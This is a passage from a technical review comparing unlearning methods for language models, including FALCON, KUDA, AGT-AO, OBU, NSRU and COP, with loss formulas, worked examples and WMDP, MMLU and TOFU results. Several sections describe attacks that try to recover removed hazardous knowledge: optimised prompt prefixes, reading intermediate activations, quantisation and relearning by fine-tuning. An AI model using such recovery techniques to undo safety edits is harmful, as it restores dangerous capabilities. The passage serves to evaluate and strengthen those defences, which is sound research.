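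rescaled to length 1. If $r=(3,4)$ and the only dominant direction is $(1,0)$, then $w=1$ gives the target $(0,1)$, while $w=0.5$ gives about $(0.35,0.94)$. The method also allows for added noise or a further transformation of the target.

The forget loss is contrastive, meaning that it rewards similarity to one vector relative to similarity to others. Let $s^+$ be the cosine similarity between the edited activation and the target, and $s^-$ its cosine similarity to the original activation. With a single original activation for comparison, the loss is

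$$L_f = -\log\frac{e^{s^+/T}}{e^{s^+/T}+e^{s^-/T}},$$

averaged over the batch, where the temperature $T$ is 0.7. Suppose the target is perpendicular to the original activation. At the start $s^+=0$ and $s^-=1$, so the loss is 1.64. When the activation reaches the target, the loss is 0.21 and its slope has fallen to about a quarter of its initial value, so the push weakens as forgetting succeeds. The lowest value lies beyond the target, halfway between it and the reverse of the original activation. Only direction counts, so nobody has to find the right length for the target, as RMU requires.

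The retain loss is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the edited and original activations on retained text, so it also ignores length. Doubling a retained activation from $(3,4)$ to $(6,8)$ adds nothing to this loss, whereas RMU's squared distance would be 25. Later layers rescale their inputs, which hides part of such a change, but the corrections they add back would be smaller relative to the doubled vector. The edit could therefore do some damage to the model's performance on retained text without raising the loss.

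### The update

If the two gradients conflict, FALCON projects the forget gradient by the same rule as GRU. The update then follows a weighted sum of the projected forget gradient $\tilde g_f$ and the retain gradient $g_r$:

$$\alpha\,\tilde g_f + \beta\, g_r .$$

Hu and colleagues also change the weights when the gradients conflict, typically from $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=1.2$ to $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=1.8$. This change can matter far more than the projection. At a cosine of $-0.01$, projection shortens the forget gradient by only 0.005%, while lowering $\alpha$ cuts its contribution by 75%.

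With the earlier gradients $g_r=(2,0)$ and $g_f=(-1,2)$, the projected forget gradient is $(0,2)$ and the weighted sum is $(3.6,0.4)$. Without projection, the same weights would give $(3.4,0.4)$. To first order, a step of size $\eta$ lowers the retain loss by $7.2\eta$ with projection and $6.8\eta$ without it. The step also raises the forget loss, by $2.8\eta$ with projection and $2.6\eta$ without it. In cases like this, the step mainly restores retained knowledge, and forgetting has to happen at other steps.

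FALCON passes the result to Sophia, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update using an estimate of the loss's curvature. This rescaling, like Adam's, can turn a projected update back towards the retain gradient.

### Results against RMU

The table shows accuracy in per cent. Hu and colleagues prioritized MMLU when choosing each method's settings, then compared how much hazardous knowledge the methods removed.

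| Model | Method | WMDP biology ↓ | WMDP cyber ↓ | MMLU ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 63.7 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 28.9 | 57.4 |
| | FALCON | 26.7 | 25.3 | 57.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | Original | 65.4 | 42.6 | 61.8 |
| | RMU | 50.8 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| | FALCON | 27.7 | 25.3 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Original | 66.9 | 41.9 | 59.7 |
| | RMU | 31.1 | 25.5 | 57.4 |
| | FALCON | 28.0 | 24.3 | 57.9 |

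FALCON removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU in all three models, with equal or slightly better MMLU accuracy. The gap was by far the largest on Yi-6B-Chat, where the mutual information estimates also suggested a more complicated overlap between biology and cybersecurity. FALCON needed to edit only one layer, while RMU edited three.

The MMLU average again hides damage to neighbouring subjects. In Yi-6B-Chat, accuracy on computer security fell from 72% to 23%, which is about chance, and accuracy on virology fell from 47% to 31%. High-school biology dropped from 78% to 68% and professional medicine from 67% to 58%, and both drops were well beyond the standard errors of about three points. A developer would normally want to keep these subjects, but neither the cosine retain loss nor the projection protected them. The retain set was encyclopedia text, so its gradient probably carried little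 information about them.

### What each part of FALCON contributes

Hu and colleagues also removed one component at a time from FALCON on Yi-6B-Chat.

| Version | WMDP ↓ | MMLU ↑ |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 27.5 | 60.3 |
| Squared-distance loss instead of contrastive loss | 50.7 | 61.4 |
| No gradient projection | 27.4 | 58.4 |
| Random targets | 27.6 | 57.6 |

The contrastive loss causes the forgetting. The original model scored 51.0% on all of WMDP, so if these figures cover the whole benchmark, the version with squared distance removed almost no knowledge. Squared distance can still work, as it does in RMU, but its target length and loss weights need tuning, and settings chosen for the contrastive loss may not suit it.

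Projection made no difference to forgetting but raised MMLU accuracy by 1.9 points. Each MMLU score has a standard error of 0.39 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between training runs might explain it, but Hu and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

This gain is puzzling because FALCON is deliberately applied to a layer where the gradients are already almost perpendicular, so projection should have little to correct. The gradients may conflict more in Yi-6B-Chat than in Mistral-7B, where the researchers measured them. Small corrections could also add up over many steps. But the change in loss weights is at least as plausible an explanation. A cosine that fluctuates around zero is often negative, and whenever it is, the forget weight drops from 0.8 to 0.2, however slight the conflict. The paper doesn't specify whether the version without projection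 also left out this change. If it did, the 1.9 points measure the combined effect of both.

The targets made a slightly larger difference, which is also hard to explain. If the entries of $r$ are as likely to be negative as positive, ten directions out of 4,096 account for only 0.24% of its squared length on average, so removing them hardly changes $r$. The effect would be easier to explain if $r$ had only positive entries, as in RMU, because such vectors point in similar directions and might overlap heavily with a dominant direction.

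Hu and colleagues tried to recover the removed knowledge from Yi-6B-Chat. They read intermediate activations as if they were predictions of the next word, but accuracy stayed near the unlearned model's. They also optimised prompt prefixes automatically for up to 2,000 rounds, which raised biology accuracy from 27.7% to at most 28.9%. Wrapping the questions in a chat format didn't help. As with RMU, the prefixes may have failed only because the attack had no useful gradient to follow.

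The paper's introduction mentions fine-tuning as a way to restore unwanted knowledge, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include further training. The omission matters because an RMU-edited Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 points of accuracy on hazardous questions in the relearning test from *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026).

### KUDA

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also turns activations away from their original direction, but it protects retained text by confining each update to input directions that this text hardly uses, rather than by comparing the forget and retain gradients.

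KUDA uses causal tracing to choose which layers to train. This method adds noise to a prompt until the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activation of one component at a time. The components that restore most of the answer's probability presumably retrieve the fact. KUDA selects four consecutive layers whose MLPs score highly, skipping the earliest layers, and trains only the last matrix of each MLP. In the ablation experiments, these were layers 6 to 9, close to RMU's choice. Also training part of the attention mechanism reduced Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to 33.1%, and the model kept more of its biology knowledge.

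The forget loss has no target. It depends only on the cosine similarity $s$ between the edited and original activations:

$$L_f = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(1-s)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The slope with respect to $s$ is 1 when the two directions coincide. By the time they are at a right angle, it has fallen to 0.24 if $\beta=2$ but only to 0.95 if $\beta=0.1$, so a small $\beta$ keeps pushing hard. At the very start the edited and original activations are identical. Cosine similarity is flat at its maximum, so the loss has no gradient there, and small numerical differences presumably set training in motion. FALCON's target provides a direction from the first step.

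KUDA adds a retain loss based on the distance between edited and original activations, with no weight to tune. Before training, it runs retained text through the original model and collects the inputs $k$ to each matrix it will edit. It averages the products $kk^{\top}$ and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions along which retained inputs have an average squared size below a threshold $\tau$. If $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto those directions, the gradient $\nabla_W L$ becomes

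$$\nabla_W L\,P .$$

Suppose the retained inputs are $(2,0.1)$ and $(2,-0.1)$. Their average squared size is 4 along the first direction and 0.01 along the second, so with $\tau=0.05$ KUDA allows changes only along the second. Projection changes a gradient row of $(3,1)$ to $(0,1)$. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the output for the first retained input by $0.1\eta$ instead of $6.1\eta$. For a forget input of $(1,2)$, the change is $2\eta$ instead of $5\eta$, so protecting the retained inputs also reduces forgetting.

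The threshold $\tau$ is a compromise, because retained text rarely leaves any direction completely unused and Fang and colleagues found that a strict rule blocked forgetting. For Zephyr-7B, forgetting was incomplete at $\tau=0.001$, so they used 0.002, while the model trained on the Harry Potter books needed 0.08. KUDA therefore replaces the loss weight with a threshold that also has to be chosen for each model.

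KUDA projects the combined gradient of both losses. The retain gradient for a matrix is a sum of outer products with retained inputs, so the projection removes nearly all of it. The retain loss can then repair little damage, so most of the protection must come from restricting the updates.

Fang and colleagues compared KUDA with RMU on three models. The arrows run from the original model's accuracy to the edited model's.

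| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 63.8 → 29.2 | 43.8 → 27.9 | 58.1 → 56.9 |
| | KUDA | 63.8 → 29.9 | 43.8 → 26.8 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 59.6 → 30.0 | 41.9 → 26.3 | 63.3 → 58.3 |
| | KUDA | 59.6 → 29.2 | 41.9 → 25.0 | 63.3 → 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 74.2 → 36.5 | 45.1 → 34.4 | 73.0 → 60.0 |
| | KUDA | 74.2 → 28.4 | 45.1 → 26.2 | 73.0 → 68.9 |

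In Fang and colleagues' experiments, KUDA and RMU perform about equally on Zephyr-7B. RMU's biology accuracy in these experiments is five points lower than in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and its MMLU score is half a point lower, so most of FALCON's eight-point lead over RMU on Zephyr-7B could be due to how RMU was tuned. Fang and colleagues attribute KUDA's large advantage on Qwen3-8B to differences in architecture, but a poorly chosen length for RMU's target vector could have the same effect.

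On the MUSE news articles, KUDA lowered the score for retained knowledge from 55.0 to 53.1, while RMU lowered it to 39.0. KUDA scored 0.3 on questions about the forgotten articles, far below the 33.3 of a retrained model. The paper's combined forgetting score doesn't penalise this over-forgetting.

The recovery tests for KUDA included detecting whether a text was in the training data, using prompts that stress key words, and rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy stayed between 29% and 30% after rounding. Fang and colleagues didn't train their edited models further either.

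### AGT-AO

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGTAO*, add a penalty for gradient conflict to a variant of SimNPO, a forget loss on output probabilities. Their method, AGT-AO, also trains the model to keep forgetting even when something disturbs its activations.

If $s$ is the cosine between the forget and retain gradients, the penalty is

$$\left(\frac{1-s}{2}\right)^{\gamma}\ \text{if } s<0, \qquad 0\ \text{otherwise}.$$

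The experiments use $\gamma=1$, so the penalty is 1 for exact opposition, just over 0.5 for the slightest conflict and zero at a right angle. The jump at zero doesn't affect training, which uses only the penalty's slope. That slope is the same for every degree of conflict, so each step pushes the cosine between the gradients upwards equally hard. Unlike projection, which corrects only the current update, the penalty moves the weights towards a region where the two gradients conflict less.

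The second part of the method searches for a small change to the activations of forget text, at layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, that undoes as much of the forgetting as possible. It then updates the weights so that the forgetting holds despite that change. This part runs only after the first pass through the data, and only at steps where the gradient is shorter than 60% of its length at the end of that pass. Without this delay, training became unstable and forgetting was much worse.

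When AGT-AO was used to remove knowledge of 20 TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B, the model's utility stayed at 0.59. A memorisation score that averages four measures fell from 0.91 to 0.01. A model retrained without the data on those authors scores 0.29, so AGT-AO suppressed the answers well past the level that leaving out the data would produce. The sample outputs include a polite denial of having any information about a forgotten author, which looks more like a refusal to answer than a sign that the knowledge was removed.

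More surprisingly, AGT-AO cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions from 44.0% to 25.3%, while accuracy on MMLU computer security rose from 65% to 68%. In the same comparison, RMU lowered computer security accuracy to 45%. If the result holds up, AGT-AO separated hazardous from ordinary security knowledge, which RMU and FALCON both failed to do. But Li, Zhang and colleagues ran their ablations only on TOFU, so they can't show which part of the method was responsible.

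They also trained their edited TOFU model further on the forget set, and the answers returned more slowly than they did after RMU.

### Does the orthogonality part help every loss?

The next table compares versions with and without the component that separates forgetting from retention. Lower forgetting scores and higher retention scores are better. For KUDA's and RMU's losses, "without" means an ordinary weighted sum. Their WMDP rows use harmless text on related subjects as the retain set, which makes forgetting and retention conflict more. The AGT-AO rows give the memorisation score and TOFU utility.

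| Forget loss and task | Component | Forgetting score, without → with | Retention score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALCON, WMDP | Projection against the retain gradient | 27.4 → 27.5 | 58.4 → 60.3 |
| KUDA, WMDP | Projection away from retained inputs | 28.6 → 27.4 | 52.5 → 55.5 |
| KUDA, Harry Potter | Same | 31.7 → 32.5 | 56.0 → 63.1 |
| RMU, WMDP | Same | 28.2 → 27.5 | 51.9 → 51.2 |
| RMU, Harry Potter | Same | 30.9 → 34.6 | 58.4 → 53.6 |
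| AGT-AO, TOFU | Soft penalty | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.39 → 0.59 |
| AGT-AO, TOFU | Projection instead of penalty | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.39 → 0.47 |

In KUDA and AGT-AO, as in FALCON's ablation, the orthogonality component mainly protects retention and changes forgetting little. The effect on retention seems larger in both than in FALCON, though TOFU utility and MMLU accuracy aren't comparable scales. KUDA's scores on the WMDP task with related text differ by about a point between two tables in its paper, so a gain of three points is probably real, but RMU's loss of 0.7 points is probably noise.

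The exception is RMU's loss, where adding KUDA's projection made both forgetting and retention worse on the Harry Potter task. Fang and colleagues attribute this to RMU's use of squared distance for both forgetting and retention. Another likely reason is that RMU pushes the activations of every forget token toward the same point. The easiest way to do that is to change the weights along input directions that all text shares, but the projection blocks those directions. KUDA's loss can be met by any change in the activations' direction, so training can use whatever weight changes the projection still allows.

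AGT-AO's soft penalty did better than projection, but the comparison covers only one model and one task. Another of its ablations suggests that the penalty can interfere with forgetting. Without the disturbed activations, the memorisation score was 0.94, slightly above the original model's 0.91, so the model had forgotten nothing. That version is close to SimNPO with a retain loss, plus the penalty. SimNPO with a retain loss but no penalty scored 0.20 in the same paper. Unless the settings differed otherwise, the penalty seems to have blocked forgetting, and training against disturbed activations seems to have overcome that effect.

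Fang and colleagues also measured the angle between the two gradients during training with related text. It was mostly between 90° and 120° for RMU, but stayed around 90° for KUDA. So, as with FALCON, projection improved retention even though the measured conflict was slight. KUDA's projection has a clearer reason to help in that situation, because it limits changes to the outputs on retained text before any damage occurs. FALCON has nothing to project against at that point, because the retain gradient is still zero. A cleaner test of FALCON's projection would compare runs with and without it, using fixed loss weights and a layer with strong conflict.

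## Can the activations of retained text be shielded from the edit?

KUDA limits its updates to input directions along which the activations of retained text are small. Several other methods do the same but protect different text, and the choice of text largely determines which knowledge the model keeps.

### Projecting a layer's inputs

A weight matrix $W$ turns an input activation $a$ into the output $Wa$. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the activations of retained text. Their span is the protected activation subspace, and $P=I-VV^{\top}$ removes whatever part of a vector lies inside it. Any protected activation has the form $a=Vc$ for some coefficients $c$. If every update $\Delta W$ is multiplied by $P$, then

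$$Pa = Vc - V(V^{\top}V)c = 0,$$
$$(W+\Delta W\,P)\,a = Wa .$$

The layer's output for that activation stays the same, whatever $\Delta W$ is.

Suppose the retained activation is $(1,0)$ and the unwanted one is $(1,1)$. Projection turns an update row $(p,q)$ into $(0,q)$, which changes the output by 0 for the retained activation and by $q$ for the unwanted one. If the unwanted activation were also $(1,0)$, its output couldn't change, and forgetting would be impossible in this layer. If it were $(1,0.1)$, $q$ would have to be ten times as large for the same effect, and the output for any retained text with a small second coordinate would then change ten times as much. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) states the general limit that the edit acts only on the part of an unwanted activation that lies outside the protected subspace.

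The idea comes from gradient projection memory, a continual-learning method that Saha, Garg and Roy introduced in 2021. For each layer, the method stores the main input directions of earlier tasks and projects later updates away from them. According to *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, two groups applied the same projection to unlearning in image classifiers in 2024.

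Shielding activations is stricter than projecting the update away from the retain-gradient subspace. Each retain gradient is a sum of outer products $g\,a^{\top}$, so an update that maps every retained $a$ to zero is also perpendicular to the gradient. The reverse isn't true, because changes to the outputs for different tokens can cancel out in the loss. Shielding works for any loss and any step length, so curvature doesn't affect it as long as the layer's inputs stay in the protected subspace. It also needs less storage. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, one protected direction requires storing 2,048 numbers, while one gradient requires about 4.2 million.

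### Protecting harmless questions from the same field

Defensive and offensive security work share much of their vocabulary, so their activations are probably similar. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that protecting a subspace computed from general text leaves defensive knowledge exposed to the edit. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU) instead computes the protected subspace from harmless queries that closely match hazardous ones. Ronchetti took 2,595 pairs of matched queries from the ConceptGuard benchmark, used the harmless queries from 2,076 pairs to compute the subspace, and kept the other 519 pairs for testing.

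OBU runs the harmless queries through the model and records the activation $h$ that enters the chosen matrix at every token. As in KUDA, it then averages the outer products, which gives the second-moment matrix

$$K = \operatorname{mean}\; h\,h^{\top}.$$

The size of $K$ depends only on the number of entries in $h$, so it takes no more memory for thousands of tokens than for ten. Its eigenvectors are like principal components, but computed without subtracting the mean, because $W$ multiplies the whole activation. Each eigenvalue is the average squared component of the activations along its eigenvector. OBU protects the fewest directions whose eigenvalues make up at least 95% of the total. With eigenvalues of 90, 6, 3 and 1, it would protect the first two.

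Ronchetti calls this 95% of the variance, though strictly it is 95% of the average squared length. The remaining 5% corresponds to about 22% of a typical activation's length, since $\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22$. The update can still act on that part, so harmless text is only partly shielded.

OBU comes in two versions. The first trains a LoRA adapter, with small matrices $A$ and $B$, and projects its input:

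$$Wh + \frac{\alpha}{k}\,BA\,Ph .$$

Here $k=8$ is the adapter's rank and $\alpha$ sets its scale. Because $P$ is part of the layer, the adapter has no effect on protected directions however Adam updates $A$ and $B$, which avoids the problem GU had with Adam's rescaling. Training uses 800 passages on offensive security and minimises $-c\tanh(L/c)$, where $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $c=5$. This limits gradient ascent by scaling the gradient of $L$ by a factor that falls from 1 when the loss is zero to 0.42 at a loss of 5 and 0.07 at a loss of 10.

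The second version edits the weights in one step, without training:

$$W' = W - W P_f P ,$$

where $P_f$ projects onto the main directions of activations on the hazardous passages. Take a harmless activation of $(1,0)$ and a hazardous one of $(1,1)$. $P$ reduces the hazardous activation to $(0,1)$, and $P_f$ turns that into $(0.5,0.5)$. Subtracting this leaves $(0.5,0.5)$, so the hazardous output is half as large but points the same way. The harmless output doesn't change.

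Ronchetti applied both versions to the matrices that write attention's results into the residual stream, in the last quarter of the layers. Measured with 100 queries, the protected directions there took up 8.0% of the dimensions on average across four models. That would seem to leave plenty of room for forgetting, but the edits used 2,076 queries and probably protected a larger share. In the residual stream, the protected share rose from 4.0% with 10 queries to 16.0% with 100 and 26.6% with 500.

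The number of unprotected directions is also a poor guide to how much forgetting is possible. By construction, these directions contain only about 5% of the squared length of harmless activations. If hazardous activations are as similar to harmless ones as Ronchetti argues, most of their squared length also lies in the protected subspace. The paper doesn't measure how much lies outside that subspace.

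### More refusals, but little loss of knowledge

The table shows the results for the projected adapter at the 95% threshold, before and after the edit. Harmful compliance is the share of the 519 hazardous test queries that the model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | Harmful compliance (%) | WMDP cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
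| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

In three of the four models, accuracy on the WMDP cyber questions barely changed, so the edit removed almost none of the knowledge those questions test. The large improvement on Qwen3.5-4B came mostly from more refusals. Ronchetti suggests that the adapter makes technical answers less likely, which helps only if the model already tends to refuse. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused before the edit and didn't start to afterwards. Granite-4.2-3B did lose most of its measurable cyber knowledge, but its MMLU accuracy fell by 20 points.

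All four models still answered at least 99.8% of the harmless queries. This is weak evidence that they kept their harmless expertise, because any attempt to answer counts, right or wrong. Granite scored 99.8% despite the damage to its general knowledge.

The one-step edit did worse at preventing harmful answers. Compliance hardly changed on Qwen3.5-4B, at 22.2%, and rose from 30.6% to 40.9% on Gemma-3-4B.

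Ronchetti also compared the adapter with an unprojected one on Qwen3.5-4B, using hazardous queries either alone or preceded by up to four harmless examples. Average harmful compliance was 22.6% for the original model, 10.0% with the projected adapter and 1.3% with the unprojected one. Ronchetti attributes the difference between the adapters to the unprojected one damaging the model's processing of the harmless examples. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't include MMLU scores for the unprojected adapter, which would show how much damage the projection prevented.

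The relearning test trained the edited Qwen models for 100 steps on 200 passages that the unlearning hadn't used. With the unprojected adapter, WMDP accuracy started at 47.3%, regained half of its loss after 30 steps and ended at 49.8%, slightly above the original 49.4%. Neither OBU version recovered any accuracy. But they had started at 48.2% and 48.4%, only 20 to 24 answers below the original on 1,987 questions, which is about as large as the standard error. That left almost nothing to relearn, as Ronchetti partly acknowledges, so the result is hardly evidence of durable forgetting.

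### Which text to protect

Shielding generic text seems to protect a model's general ability better than it protects related facts. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a version for large forget sets that shields the activations of 100,000 encyclopedia entries and redirects each unwanted fact towards an end-of-text signal. When this version was used to remove 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B, the average probability of the original answers fell from 22.1% to 0. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 12.9 to 13.1, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6% to 12.4%. On a second dataset, the method was much less effective at removing facts. The probability of the original answers fell only from 33.8% to 25.3%, and accuracy on neighbouring facts still fell from 29.6% to 25.3%.

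OBU's result on Granite-4.2-3B looks like the opposite failure, since protecting harmless queries about sensitive subjects didn't preserve general knowledge. But the two methods differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. Ronchetti didn't run OBU with generic text in place of the matched queries, so the main argument for matching is plausible but untested.

In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) take NSRU's protected subspace from each benchmark's own retain set. Ronchetti groups NSRU with ZeroUnlearn as methods that protect generic text, which isn't quite right for NSRU. For TOFU, the retain set consists of questions about the other invented authors, which closely resemble the forget set. NSRU puts projected adapters on the attention matrices of the last 16 layers. It trains them so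 that the model gives a prewritten refusal to each unwanted question and is less likely to give the original answer, and it adds an ordinary retain loss.

After Llama-3.1-8B was edited to forget 10 TOFU authors, its extraction strength on answers about them fell from 0.96 to zero. Word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors stayed almost unchanged at 0.96. But the forget-quality p-value was about one in a million, so the edited model was still easy to distinguish from a retrained one, which isn't surprising for a model trained to refuse.

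In the ablations, NSRU depended more on its retain loss than on its projection. Utility was 0.69 with both, 0.61 without the projection, and zero when the projection was kept but the retain loss was removed. One likely reason is that NSRU takes a single token from each retained example and protects at most 128 of the 4,096 available directions, about 3%. Activations at other tokens may lie largely outside that subspace.

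On WMDP, NSRU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. Average accuracy on harmless subjects close to the target, such as college biology and genetics, fell from 64.9% to 63.9%. When the target was cybersecurity, accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell by three points. RMU and FALCON damaged neighbouring subjects much more. How far NSRU beats RMU in general is harder to tell, because Ju and colleagues' RMU baseline scored at chance on MMLU, while the model that Li and colleagues edited with RMU lost only a point.

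The choice of threshold also matters. Raising OBU's threshold from 95% to 99% on Granite-4.2-3B brought MMLU accuracy back from 32% to 43%, but WMDP accuracy also rose from 28% to 33%. Fang and colleagues faced the same trade-off when choosing KUDA's threshold. OBU's subspace also grew when the number of queries increased from 100 to 500. If new harmless queries keep adding directions, users' queries will probably have activations that the subspace doesn't cover.

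### Constraining a layer's outputs

An edit can also apply orthogonality to a layer's outputs, but this protects retained text less. ZeroUnlearn's version for small forget sets multiplies $W$ from the left by a matrix that removes the directions of the layer's original outputs for the unwanted facts. The layer then can't produce anything along those directions for any input. If an unwanted output was $(1,0)$ and a retained one is $(3,4)$, the first component of the retained output also becomes zero. An additional loss on encyclopedia entries limits the damage elsewhere but can't restore that component.

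The harm is small when there are few facts to remove. Removing 50 facts from a layer with 3,072 outputs takes away at most 1.6% of its directions, so Lin and colleagues use this version for small forget sets. When removing 50 facts at a time, it reduced the probability of the original answers to zero on one dataset in Llama-3.1-8B, with a moderate loss of neighbouring facts.

Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, penalise overlap instead of forbidding it. Their method, ReGLU, trains an adapter $BA$, whose output is always a combination of the columns of $B$. It collects the main directions of the layer's outputs on retained text in a matrix $P_B$ and adds the penalty

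$$\lVert B^{\top}P_B\rVert^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared inner products between the two sets of columns. The penalty is zero when the adapter writes only in directions that retained outputs don't use. But the adapter can still change retained outputs. If a retained output is $(1,0)$ and the adapter adds $(0,5)$ to it, the penalty is zero despite the large change. The method therefore relies on later layers ignoring the added component.

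ReGLU also chooses its starting directions to affect unwanted text more than retained text. It computes second-moment matrices $C_f$ and $C_r$ from the outputs on the forget and retain sets, and takes the leading eigenvectors of

$$(1-\beta)\,C_f-\beta\,C_r .$$

Suppose forget outputs have an average squared size of 4 along one direction and 3 along another, while the values for retained outputs are 8 and 1. With $\beta=0.3$, the directions score 0.4 and 1.8, so ReGLU ranks the second higher, although the first is stronger in the forget text. The value 0.3 also worked best in the experiments.

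Xiao, Mo and colleagues compared only versions of Zephyr-7B that kept at least 95% of their original MMLU accuracy. With the gradient-difference loss, ordinary adapters lowered biology accuracy from 64.7% to 58.0% and cyber accuracy from 44.5% to 37.3%. ReGLU lowered them to 41.8% and 28.4%. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement on biology, and the starting directions accounted for most of the improvement on cyber. However, the model still kept much more biology knowledge with ReGLU than with NSRU.

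ReGLU scored 0.87 for orthogonality, where 1 means no overlap with retained directions, compared with 0.82 without the penalty. If the score follows the paper's formula, random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average above 0.999, so the trained adapter still overlapped considerably with retained outputs.

### Deletion requests that arrive one after another

A company may receive a new deletion request every week, and each edit can undo earlier ones or add to their damage. In *FG-OrIU*, Feng, Tu and colleagues (2025) studied this in image models that had to forget 80 of 100 faces in four batches of 20. With one existing method, accuracy on the first batch was 0.05% immediately after its removal but rose to 15.2% after the second batch was removed, so some of the forgotten ability had returned.

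For each layer, FG-OrIU keeps a forget subspace for the features of forgotten classes and a retained subspace for the features of the remaining classes. Its loss pushes the features of forgotten images out of the forget subspace and keeps those of remaining images in the retained subspace. FG-OrIU also confines gradients to the forget subspace and removes their component along the retained subspace. After each request to forget, the forget subspace grows and the retained subspace shrinks.

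The published gradient formula subtracts both unwanted parts from the original gradient, which can remove the same component twice. For example, if the forget direction is $(0,1)$ and the retained direction is $(1,0)$, a gradient row of $(3,1)$ becomes $(-3,1)$, which reverses the retained component instead of removing it. Applying the two projections one after the other gives $(0,1)$, which matches the paper's description.

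After all four batches, accuracy on every forgotten face was zero. Accuracy on the 20 remaining faces rose from 74.5% before unlearning to 80.5%, probably because the model had fewer faces to tell apart and trained further on them. Feng and colleagues then froze the edited network and trained a new final classifier on top of it. This recovered between 15% and 70% of the original performance on forgotten faces for the other methods, but almost none for FG-OrIU. Retraining the whole model would have been a harder test.

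COP (Continual Orthogonal Projection), from *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, applies activation projection to successive unlearning requests in language models. It protects the activations of earlier forget sets, not of retained text, to keep each earlier forget loss unchanged. If that loss rises, the forgotten knowledge may return, and if it falls further, the model loses utility by forgetting more than was requested.

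After each request, COP runs the forget set through the edited model and collects the inputs to every layer. It removes the part that earlier directions already cover and adds the strongest remaining directions to a stored subspace, up to 256 per layer. It then projects all later gradients away from this subspace, including the retain gradient, because a retain step could also bring back forgotten text. COP doesn't need to keep the forget sets, which matters if the law requires their deletion.

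The paper proves that this protection can be exact for a whole network. If the subspaces cover every layer's inputs for an example, the first layer gives the same output, so the second receives the same input, and so on to the end. The model's answer then stays the same however large the update steps are. The proof requires every trainable weight to be in a projected matrix, and the projection must apply to the final update, after any rescaling by the optimiser. The experiments met neither condition, because some weights outside the projected matrices remained trainable and Adam rescaled the gradients after projection. The 256-direction limit also left part of each forget set unprotected.

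The main experiment removed ten TOFU authors in five requests of two authors each. All the methods in the table include a retain loss. Refusal training teaches the model to answer "I don't know". Before unlearning, the one-billion-parameter Llama model had a utility of 0.60 and an extraction strength of 0.73, while the three-billion-parameter model had a utility of 0.67 and an extraction strength of 0.89.

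| Forget loss | Utility (1B), without → with COP | Extraction strength (1B) | Utility (3B), without → with COP | Extraction strength (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.16 → 0.46 | 0.03 → 0.07 | 0.22 → 0.57 | 0.03 → 0.12 |
| NPO | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.08 → 0.05 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.05 → 0.06 |
| SimNPO | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Refusal training | 0.04 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.07 | 0.06 → 0.48 | 0.07 → 0.11 |

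COP prevented the collapse of gradient ascent and refusal training, and helped the other two losses less. In most cases, the model retained slightly more of the answers targeted for removal than it did without COP. COP also helped when the three-billion-weight model was trained to forget 20 real people from RWKU in five requests. With SimNPO, final utility rose from 0.62 to 0.72. With NPO, utility stayed at about 0.60, but word overlap with the targeted answers fell from 0.12 to 0.04.

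These results support using COP to limit collateral damage more than for its original purpose of preserving earlier deletions. Even without COP, extraction strength on the forgotten authors stayed low throughout the five requests, so there was little sign of earlier deletions being reversed. COP probably protects retained knowledge because questions about forgotten and retained authors produce similar activations, so shielding one group partly shields the other. The experiments used a single random seed and did not test relearning.

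ONPO protects previous requests with stored gradients instead of activations. *Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual LLM Unlearning* reports that ONPO balances forget quality and utility better than gradient ascent or NPO when TOFU requests arrive in sequence. ONPO protects the earlier forget losses only against first-order changes, whereas COP protects any loss for activations inside its subspace.

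COP's protected subspace never shrinks, so each request leaves fewer free directions for the next. A layer with 2,048 inputs, as in the smaller Llama model, could run out after eight requests if each added the maximum of 256 directions. Forgetting could stall sooner if a new request's activations already lay in the protected subspace. A lower limit per request would delay running out of directions, but in the experiments utility fell as the limit dropped from 256 to 64 and 16.

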